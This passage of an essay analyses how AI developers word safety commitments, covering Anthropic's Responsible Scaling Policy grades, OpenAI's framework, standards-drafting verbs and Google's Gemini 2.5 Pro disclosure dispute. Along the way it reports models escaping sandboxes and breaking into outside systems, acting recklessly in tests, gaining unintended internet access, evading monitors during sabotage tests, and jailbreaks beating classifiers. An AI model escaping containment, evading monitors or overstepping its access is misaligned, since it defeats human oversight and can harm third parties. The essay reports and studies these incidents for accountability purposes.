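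The models' own judgment, which should have been a second safeguard, also failed. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about such tests.

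Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sandboxing in training and evaluations among the company's "blocking interventions". That label describes the purpose of a sandbox, but the incidents show that a sandbox may at times block nothing. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic was more careful and graded its claims by confidence, describing catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment as "likely to be mitigated" and from another kind as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is more informative than a flat "prevents", although readers could attach quite different probabilities to "somewhat likely".

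OpenAI had a similar failure in July 2026, when unreleased models escaped a controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident. That may be right, but it is a claim about how the safeguards would have performed, and they did not stop those models in July. In the Astra card, OpenAI came closer to reporting operating effectiveness when it said it had paused noncompliant internal workloads until they complied with its new safeguards.

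The monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex ran almost all the time, as OpenAI intended, but still missed dangerous prompts. OpenAI needed a better monitor to fix this, because running the existing one more diligently would not have helped.

### What a measured result adds

A test result with a count, conditions and a date can tell a reader more than a promise like "we will maintain strong safeguards", which hardly anyone could show to be broken. Such a result can also be shown to be wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. A false result can also expose a company to legal liability. Even so, people who want firm commitments tend to distrust capability language, often with good reason.

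To interpret a percentage, readers need to know what was tested and how many cases there were. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This rate is impressive, but it covers a single technique and was given without the number of cases. OpenAI likewise gave the Safety Reasoner's 77.8% without the size of the test set. That figure could mean that it caught 14 of 18 prompts or 1,400 of 1,800. With 18 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to 91%, but with 1,800 it runs from about 76% to 80%.

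Even a large sample can mislead if the monitors used to count failures have become less reliable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, and when it asked the model to commit certain acts of sabotage, the model sometimes evaded its monitors. Part of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehavior that the monitors missed. This is far from certain, since most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

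Developers also choose which results to put first. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that Anthropic had given little emphasis to declines in safety and placed them under a reassuring headline. For example, Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic was more direct in the summary of its next card, where it acknowledged that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

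OpenAI could have followed "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors" with a passage like this, using only figures from the same card:

> In December 2025 and January 2026, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of our Safety Reasoner, which we had attached to GPT-5.2-thinking and later GPT-5.2-Codex. They submitted 21, of which six worked on all six of our test requests and another 14 worked on at least four. We did not delay the release of GPT-5.3-Codex to fix them.

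Readers of this version would learn that determined people could get past the monitor, roughly how much effort it took, and that these people tested it on models earlier than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI would still be free to launch its next model with a weaker monitor.

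## Statements about current practice, plans and aims

Readers who want to know how a developer will treat its next model often have to rely on statements about its current practices or plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a major policy document full of such statements. OpenAI wrote most of its document in the present tense, while Anthropic labeled its statements by how firmly it stands behind them.

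### OpenAI's present tense

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Its passage on safeguards begins "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations". If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the model "is not deployed unless" OpenAI takes further measures that reduce it enough. Readers can take these statements as reports of what OpenAI was doing in May, or as rules that OpenAI must follow until it changes the framework.

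The first reading has decent support. OpenAI said in the introduction that it wrote the framework partly "to document our current technical and organizational processes", and that it expected its approach to keep evolving. It also used "will" in some sentences, such as the one saying it "will complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months". Most of these sentences concern reports, reviews and updates, not safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company wrote promises where it intended them and chose not to write one about safeguards.

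OpenAI's phrase "is not deployed unless" is better read as a rule than as a report of a habit. It covers any model above the acceptable level, including models that OpenAI has not built yet. Unless OpenAI was describing particular models it had held back, it must have been stating a policy of holding such models back, which is a rule. OpenAI also described compliance reviews to ensure that its risk managers "adhere to this Framework", and staff cannot adhere to a mere description of what they happen to be doing. California's requirement that large developers comply with their published frameworks also supports this reading.

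The second reading is therefore stronger for this sentence, though not for the whole document. For three of the four risks, OpenAI wrote "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm", which reported its practice at the time. The choice of reading hardly matters for "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations", because OpenAI decides what is appropriate.

Suppose that a month after publication OpenAI releases a model above the acceptable level, without further safeguards, because a competitor has released something similar. If the sentence was a report of current practice, it was true in May, and OpenAI's mistake would be to leave it uncorrected. OpenAI committed to keeping the framework up to date with its policies and procedures, but it set no deadline for correcting a description after practice changes. It promised to publish a log of material changes within 30 days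 of an update, but the 30 days start when OpenAI revises the text, even if its practice changed earlier.

If the sentence were a rule, OpenAI would break it by releasing the model without revising the rule first. The framework seems to let OpenAI revise the rule on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the change on 30 June. Anthropic has less room to do this, because it must publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day that version takes effect.

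Statements about plans can go out of date just as quickly. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the report as saying "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally". This is weaker than saying that Anthropic planned not to release the model, and it would still have been true when written if Anthropic had started planning a release the following week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, made a stronger claim: "This model is going to be internal-use only." That may be a good forecast, but the statement Axios quoted did not commit Anthropic to it.

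### Anthropic's four grades

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, current as of 2 December 2026, distinguishes four kinds of statement, listed here from firmest to loosest.

| Grade | Anthropic's description | A clause of this grade | When Anthropic would be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance measure | "We commit to the following" | It will share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees | When it fails to do so |
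| Company plan | Plans "which we expect to achieve" whatever other companies do | "We will apply protections at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections" to more uses if models can replace scarce weapons experts | If it never expected to do this or dropped the plan silently; on a strict reading, also if it failed to do it |
| Roadmap goal | "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" | "We aim to establish comprehensive, centralized records" of AI development | If it hid the result |
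| Industry recommendation | "We aspire to advance" these | A developer "should make a strong argument" that even state-backed teams could not use its most advanced models to cause catastrophe | If it stopped promoting the recommendation, but not if it fell short of it |

The top grade also includes a few promises that depend on competitors. For instance, Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing AI that can automate research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

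The labels are helpful, and few developers have been so explicit, but Anthropic did not always keep the categories separate. Its list of company plans says it will achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which all critical AI development is logged and other AI systems check the logs for signs of sabotage. Anthropic's roadmap says the company aims to do this by January 2027. A footnote to the list describes its contents as "commitments" taken from elsewhere in the policy "and associated artifacts", and says the list should not be read as adding any plans. According to the policy, the roadmap is one of the places where Anthropic describes these plans more fully. The project is therefore probably a goal, despite the word "will".

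A statement can also prove firmer than it looks when read in its source. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that it plans to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons. On its own, that would be only an aim, but a few lines later Anthropic added that "we can and will maintain the rigor of our protections", which agrees with the promise in its policy.

Mowshowitz did not think the grades meant much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that the roadmap contained goals and not commitments, "despite the commitments also not being commitments". Mowshowitz did not count them as commitments because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. This objection is fair for the clauses about releasing models but less fair for the governance measures, since an employee could tell whether Anthropic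 had shared a report with 200 people or with 20.

### When a description creates a duty to disclose

Anthropic's risk reports contain many present-tense descriptions. Its policy requires it either to keep to the safeguards it describes, including those it plans to introduce shortly, or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations".

Suppose a risk report states that two people must approve every transfer of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Anthropic later reduces this to one. Anthropic has complied if the next report mentions the change. If it doesn't, a former employee who knows about the change could show a breach by comparing the two reports, without anyone having to settle whether one approver is enough. Owens attached a duty to warn to predictions, and Anthropic has in effect made that duty a written rule.

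The clause does little to stop Anthropic from weakening a safeguard. The policy adds only that Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, and Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy. A report may describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next one may appear six months later, so a change made the day after the first report's cutoff could stay out of these reports for about seven months.

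The August 2026 report described a serious failure of this system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

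Anthropic had a model review what people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic raised the risk rating it had published in February from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that similar problems it did not know about were more likely.

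The gap already existed when Anthropic published its first risk report in February. That report had not considered the contractor platforms at all, so its description was incomplete from the start rather than simply becoming outdated as practice changed. Anthropic corrected the description in its next report, which is roughly how the system ought to work, although it published the correction about four months after the gap closed. Disclosure wouldn't excuse every lapse, however, because Anthropic also promises in its current policy to maintain these protections, and reporting a failure to maintain them would not fulfill that promise.

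A duty to report changes is also of little use when the company hasn't noticed them. Mowshowitz pointed out that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He had been skeptical of the risk reports but came to value them for revealing alarming information, assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

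Outside reviewers can partly test that assumption. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data, which gave METR much more evidence than readers of the public report alone would have had. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

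The clause applies to risk reports, so descriptions elsewhere can become outdated without triggering it. On 19 October the roadmap still contained a passage about "today's models" in which Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low", although it had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low" two months earlier. The passage is dated 22 February, so it is not exactly false, but a hurried reader could easily miss the date.

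### What a public goal can do without a promise

Anthropic promises to maintain its roadmap and to report whether it meets the goals on it, but does not promise to meet them. Each risk report must also cover changes to the roadmap and any failures. The company hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function", helping people in different departments coordinate and get resources for safety work that competes with commercial priorities.

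Anthropic's main evidence that public goals work is its earlier success in building the ASL-3 protections, which it did under an earlier version of its policy. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, that version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, and version 3.0 removed this commitment. The success may therefore be due more to the threat of a pause than to a public goal, so it is weak evidence that public goals work on their own.

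There are still good reasons to expect some effect. Missing a goal with a date and a clear test is embarrassing, particularly if the company has to publish the result and cannot hide the original wording. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has finished, changed or dropped, preserves earlier wording and target dates. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive an unredacted roadmap. Many employees will know whether the work happened, and the company presumably cares what they think.

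Embarrassment is unlikely to be enough to make Anthropic meet a goal when doing so would mean delaying a profitable model. Critics could accuse it of missing a target, but not of breaking a promise. Anthropic can also change the target. It says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious just because it can't achieve them, which leaves it free to lower a goal because its priorities have changed. A vague goal also exerts little pressure, since a company that judges its own progress can usually interpret the goal as met.

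Mowshowitz thinks the line between goals and commitments matters less than it seems, because developers' documents are best taken "seriously" but not "literally". Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to respond to an obvious danger even if no threshold requires it. Mowshowitz would prefer them to honor their thresholds even when that seems pointless.

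### The roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic had removed five goals from the roadmap by 19 October 2026. It counted four as completed and retired the fifth. The table lists each stage of the security projects goal separately because Anthropic changed that goal twice.

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Result according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Replaced by the next two goals | Completed by 2 April, with two projects under way |
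| Plan a prototype of extremely secure working conditions | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Achieved |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | None | Judged complete on 8 July |
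| Train and test Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | One deadline reworded in July | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a respectable record, though some of the goals were easy. Anthropic had been "highly confident" that it would finish the data report and choose its first security projects, and neither required a research breakthrough. After the data report, it had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one. It announced that it would not, explaining that other internal processes would keep the work moving.

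The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in meeting it. It built an automated system and compared the system's attacks with those from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways around the classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic made 24 comparisons, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the system finds as many different weaknesses as all the participants together. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and judged the result.

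Anthropic treats goals and obligations differently, as the postponed security project shows. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and listed this among the cases where it "fell short". In May 2026, ten days before the first phase of the prototype was due, it postponed that phase by 138 days and recorded this as a change of date. It reasonably wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. When it declared the project "broadly achieved" in October, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description.

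The constitution goal had the most mixed result. Claude's constitution is a public document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. In February, Anthropic said it would update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the changed text, and called the edit a clarification. The edit could move the deadline by months. If Anthropic changed the text on 1 January and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would be 1 April on a natural reading of the original wording and 30 August under the new wording.

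Anthropic also admitted that it had not tested its arguments about Claude's alignment as extensively as it had intended. It had stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because those checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop, but the word "retired" makes the outcome sound tidier than it was, since Anthropic had written in February that it would test those arguments "thoroughly". Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, became an important part of its assessments, although Anthropic had been less confident about using it than about the rest of the goal.

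Other goals remain open, including automated investigations of attacks and the "eyes on everything" logs, both due on 1 January 2027. In October, Anthropic added goals to publish a policy proposal on giving outside evaluators deeper access by 15 December and another on the pace of AI development by 15 January. For the second, Anthropic said it would publish either a proposal or its reasons for not making one, so either would meet the goal.

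## Words of obligation and the qualifications that weaken them

A sentence that uses "will" can commit a developer to no more than a public goal does. Engineers who write technical standards have long faced a similar problem, because manufacturers need to know which sentences are requirements and which are only advice. The engineers solved it by fixing the meanings of a few verbs in advance.

### What "will" means depends on the convention

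The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical rules for the internet in numbered documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the verbs that show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY marks an option. SHOULD allows exceptions for valid reasons, provided people understand and weigh the consequences first.

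Bradner noted that writers "often" capitalized these words, which left readers unsure whether a lowercase "must" was a requirement. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) settled the question in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, ruling that only the capitalized words have the special meanings. Leiba also noted that much binding text uses none of the key words, so even under a written convention, readers can't find every requirement by searching for those words.

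Other organizations define these words slightly differently. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, share drafting rules that reserve "shall" for requirements and "can" for possibility or capability (ISO/IEC, 2021). NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* is a checklist for the agency's engineers.

| Word | Bradner | ISO/IEC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | Requirement | Requirement |
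| must | Requirement | Constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature | Not defined |
| will | Not defined | Not an approved form | Fact or declaration of purpose |
| should | Default that needs a good reason to depart from | Recommendation | Goal |
| may | Option | Permission | Not defined |
| can | Not defined | Possibility or capability | Not defined |

None of the three uses "will" for a requirement. *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, from the engineering association IEEE, explicitly rules out that use and allows the word only in statements of fact.

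Almost all readers would take Anthropic's sentence "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" as a promise, because in ordinary English people commonly use "we will" to promise something they control. Under NASA's convention, the sentence would only declare a purpose, but people who write standards are telling others what to do, whereas Anthropic is talking about its own conduct. "Will" therefore binds only under a convention. A developer can write that convention down or rely on readers' ordinary understanding of promises, which its lawyers could later dispute.

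Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines phrases such as "highly capable" and "double the rate of progress" but not "will", "should" or "may". The governance section begins "We commit to the following governance measures", so each "will" in that section is in effect a promise. Elsewhere, readers have to work out what "will" means. In "This will likely require", for example, it introduces a forecast.

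"May" is just as variable. It expresses a possibility in "Specifics may change" and a freedom in "we may provide public notice". But Anthropic also used it for a ban when it wrote that a reviewing organization "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic". ISO/IEC tell drafters not to use "may not" for bans, because a negative permission is ambiguous. The context makes Anthropic's meaning clear there, but its obligation is less clear when it writes that it "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from increasing risk. NASA's engineers would call that a goal, while Bradner's definition would require Anthropic to have a good reason for not making the attempt.

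Statements in the present tense can also be ambiguous. OpenAI writes that a risky model "is not deployed unless" the company reduces the risk. This makes more sense as a rule, but an engineer might read it as a description, because an ISO drafting guide advises writers to use the present tense for information.

Even "shall" creates no duty on its own, since a standard, according to ISO/IEC, does not oblige anyone to follow it, though a law or contract that refers to it can. A manufacturer that ignores a "shall" can't claim that its product conforms. A safety framework is different because the developer that writes the rules also undertakes to follow them.

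### The ten parts of an obligation

To tell whether a company has kept a promise, a reader needs to know ten things, including the verb. The table below shows how a clause can say "will" and still require little because of any of the other nine. All the examples come from Anthropic's current policy, which is more detailed than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave an earlier version the highest score of the twelve frameworks it covered, but that score was only 34%, and the median was 18%.

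| Part | Clause | Why it may require little |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | "The external review will address" four topics | An independent reviewer does the work, and Anthropic can't command one |
| Verb | "We will aim to minimize redactions" | Anthropic only has to aim |
| Act | "We will ask the external reviewers to provide public commentary" | Asking is enough, even if no commentary appears |
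| Scope | Risk reports "will cover" internal models that "we have determined" could pose significantly greater risks | Most internal models stay out until Anthropic reaches that conclusion |
| Trigger | If Anthropic determines that a staff complaint is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" | Without that determination, Anthropic owes no prompt notice |
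| Deadline | Anthropic "will publish an analysis" of a riskier internal model "within 30 days of determining" that it is one | The clock starts when Anthropic decides, however long it has used the model |
| Standard of performance | After a substantiated complaint, Anthropic will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" | Anthropic could defend almost any response as proportional |
| Who judges | "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate | The company assesses its own work |
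| Exceptions | Anthropic "will publish a public version" of each risk report, but its reasons for redacting "include but are not limited to" four | Any other reason might also do |
| Who may amend | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) will propose changes, and the board will approve them | The company that made the promise can rewrite it |

Some of this looseness is reasonable. Anthropic can only make requests of a reviewer, because a reviewer who had to do whatever Anthropic promised would not be very independent. Anthropic also tightens several of these clauses elsewhere in the policy. The board gets quarterly updates on all staff complaints, substantiated or not. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, which lets readers see how much is missing, though not what. Its risk reports must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous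 research.

The scope, trigger and deadline clauses share a weakness in that none takes effect until Anthropic "determines" something. Suppose Anthropic starts using a new model internally on 1 January, researchers suspect by February that it is much riskier than earlier models, and the company formally reaches that conclusion on 1 April. Anthropic could then publish its analysis as late as 1 May, four months after it began using the model, and still meet its deadline. Someone has to make such judgments, and careful ones take time, but Anthropic could limit the delay by also setting a deadline for reaching a conclusion.

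A rule can be as troublesome when its trigger is unclear as when the company controls the trigger. For example, critics disputed whether one of OpenAI's safeguards rules applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Under the amendment clause, Anthropic's board only has to act "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it must hear the trust's opinion but can disregard it. But when Anthropic chooses external reviewers, it must "obtain the approval" of the trust. A reader who skimmed the two clauses could easily miss this difference.

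Anthropic at least names the people who decide. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Under such a framework, an employee who thought the company should pause would not know whom to persuade.

### When Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed

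Anthropic's promise to let outsiders review its risk reports combines several of these parts. Anthropic first states an aim, saying it "will work toward a practice of seeking" comprehensive, public reviews. It then commits to a minimum, saying it "will complete a full external review process" with at least one reviewer whenever a report both covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted".

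A model is highly capable "if we conclude" that it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines either that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five, or that AI progress has reached double its normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Anthropic defined the doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so at double the pace it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). The new pace must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

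In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that progress at a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if human researchers alone would now make only half as much progress as they used to, and AI made up the difference, AI would be responsible for half of all progress. But Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold in this way, because the overall pace would not have changed. It reasoned that the existing trend might then continue instead of accelerating. This view of the danger is defensible, but the clarification makes the duty to arrange a review less likely to apply. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

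The policy does not specify who must reach the conclusion about a model. In practice, this probably falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, because they approve the risk report in which Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An outside evaluator who disagreed with them could not trigger the review, and the policy does not give the trust a separate power to overrule them on this point.

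The condition about redactions is harder for management to control. A report meets it if Anthropic has removed information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with its conclusions. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report meets the condition. Employees who receive the unredacted report can also object if they think the public version omits too much. Outside researchers have no vote, even though the test depends on what a reasonable one would think. They could hardly judge passages they haven't seen, however. The condition also gives Anthropic a useful incentive to redact less, since it can avoid a mandatory review that way.

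Both conditions must hold, so management can prevent a mandatory review through the one it controls. Even if the trust decided that a report was significantly redacted, Anthropic would owe no review under this clause until it also concluded that a model was highly capable.

The table of plans near the start of the policy could make this commitment seem stronger. There, Anthropic says that once models can automate research, it will publish risk reports "subject to external review by at least one" qualified and disinterested party, and it doesn't mention redactions. A footnote describes that part of the table as an overview, which suggests that the narrower clause governs.

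Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to bypass both conditions. Anthropic has promised to conduct an external review of all or part of a risk report if the trust asks for one. This makes the arrangement much firmer than the minimum duty alone, because Anthropic's executives don't decide whether to request the review. But the trust never has to ask. The review could also be "public or private", and Anthropic did not say who would choose. A private review might improve Anthropic's decisions, but outsiders would learn little from it.

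The rules for conducting a review are fairly strict. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and every section of the report must go to at least one of them. Anthropic can withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must keep confidential information to themselves but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

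However, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally already approved it. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can criticize a decision to release a model, but the clause gives them no power to delay it. Anthropic says only that it will "try to work toward" having reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

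METR examined the section on automated research in the August 2026 report, whether or not the clause required it, so the wording doesn't mean that Anthropic avoids outside reviews. But a lab that wanted to do the minimum could adopt the same wording and go a long time without a mandatory review.

### Duties of result and duties of effort

Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is much stricter. It is a duty of result, which a company breaks if the promised thing does not happen, however hard its staff tried. It has no triggering condition to dispute and requires no judgment. If Anthropic published a report on 1 March and no other by 1 September, it would clearly have broken its promise. A poor report would satisfy this clause, although Anthropic lists elsewhere what each report must contain.

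Precise clauses also expose small failures, which may tempt companies to make the wording looser. Anthropic finished its 2024 evaluations three days late, which would not have been a violation if its policy had said "regularly" instead of "every three months". It later extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. One lesson it drew from its review of that year was that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". The longer interval may well have produced better tests.

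Anthropic also promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, and into sharing what it finds. This promise requires only effort, so Anthropic could keep it even if its investigators missed a serious danger. To show a breach, a critic would have to find out how many people worked on the investigation, for how long, and what they left out, and then argue that this was less than "significant". Anthropic doesn't say how to measure that, so even an auditor with full access to the records might be unable to decide.

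Duties of effort make sense where a developer can't control the result. No company can guarantee that it will find every danger in a model. If one promised that, it would either break its word through bad luck or, more likely, reinterpret the promise as something achievable. This is also a good reason for Anthropic's refusal to guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. But a company does control how much testing it does, and it can specify that amount in numbers.

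METR's template for an imaginary developer contains both vague and specific obligations. To guard against hacking, the developer needs only "best-effort" training to make the model refuse harmful requests, together with filters. To guard against chemical and biological weapons, it must verify before release that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" cannot find a universal jailbreak. A single universal jailbreak would show that the developer had failed this requirement. An auditor could also count the hours, although "thousands" should be a specific number.

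Developers reasonably object to very specific promises because safety methods change quickly. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". ISO/IEC's partial answer is to specify performance instead of design. If a standard requires a table to stay stable under a stated load, rather than to have four wooden legs, the maker can choose any design and an inspector can still test the result. ISO/IEC warn that such tests can be long and costly.

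Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers "at least as robust as" its original ones, so it can replace a classifier with something quite different if the new one is as robust. But the promise doesn't specify what the classifiers must withstand. NASA lists "robust" among the terms that engineers can't verify, along with "appropriate", "adequate", "sufficient" and "minimize", and ISO/IEC prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong". OpenAI's rule that it must have sufficiently minimized the risks before releasing a High-level model contains forms of two terms on NASA's list.

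Holding developers entirely to these standards would be unfair. A furniture engineer can replace "strong" with a weight in kilograms, but researchers have no agreed unit for resistance to jailbreaks, and a test that is demanding today may be easy for attackers next year. Developers could still write a clause naming the test they use, the score they require and the date by which they will review both. They would have to update it often, but outsiders could check it in the meantime.

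### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of a release

A firm promise is of little use if the company can argue that it does not cover the model in question. In late March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described three sets of voluntary promises that the company appeared to have broken:

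- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.
- In October 2023, it accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of governments, under which developers "publicly report" what their advanced systems can do and where they fall short.
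- In Seoul in May 2024, it promised "public transparency" about its safety evaluations. It could withhold information that would increase risk, or that was commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google considered the model "experimental" and planned to publish its model card later. Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reported that Google's general approach was to publish technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. On 2 April, Google DeepMind told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming".

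Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release by TIME's count. The card says that a detailed technical report "will be published once per model family’s release", and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. This is obligation language, but Google decides when a series becomes generally available, and therefore when the report is due. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

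The argument resumed in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

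This reply mostly addresses whether Google tested the model, while the letter was largely about when and how fully Google told the public. The critics have the better case on scope. Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was no more powerful than existing ones. None of the promises, as Nolan and Kahn described them, makes an exception for experimental releases, and the experimental label made no practical difference to someone using the model in early April.

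Google has a stronger case on timing. As Nolan and Kahn reported them, the promises included no deadline for publishing the information after a release. Google published a card after three weeks, and fuller documents later that spring and in June, so on a literal reading it may have kept its word about publishing, although critics also complained about how little the card contained. But if the promises were meant to let people judge a model's safety before relying on it, three weeks of public use without a card defeated that purpose.

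The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable. These changes would stop a developer from postponing its duty to publish by calling a release experimental or a preview, but they would not settle which models the duty covers. Earlier in 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would not publish a safety report for it. OpenAI said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

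A developer could avoid both arguments by writing: "We will publish a model card before anyone outside the company can use a new model, whatever we call the release and however the model compares with others." This would cover many minor models. A company might reasonably want to exempt some, but it would have to say which in advance.

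## The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards clause and GPT-5.3-Codex

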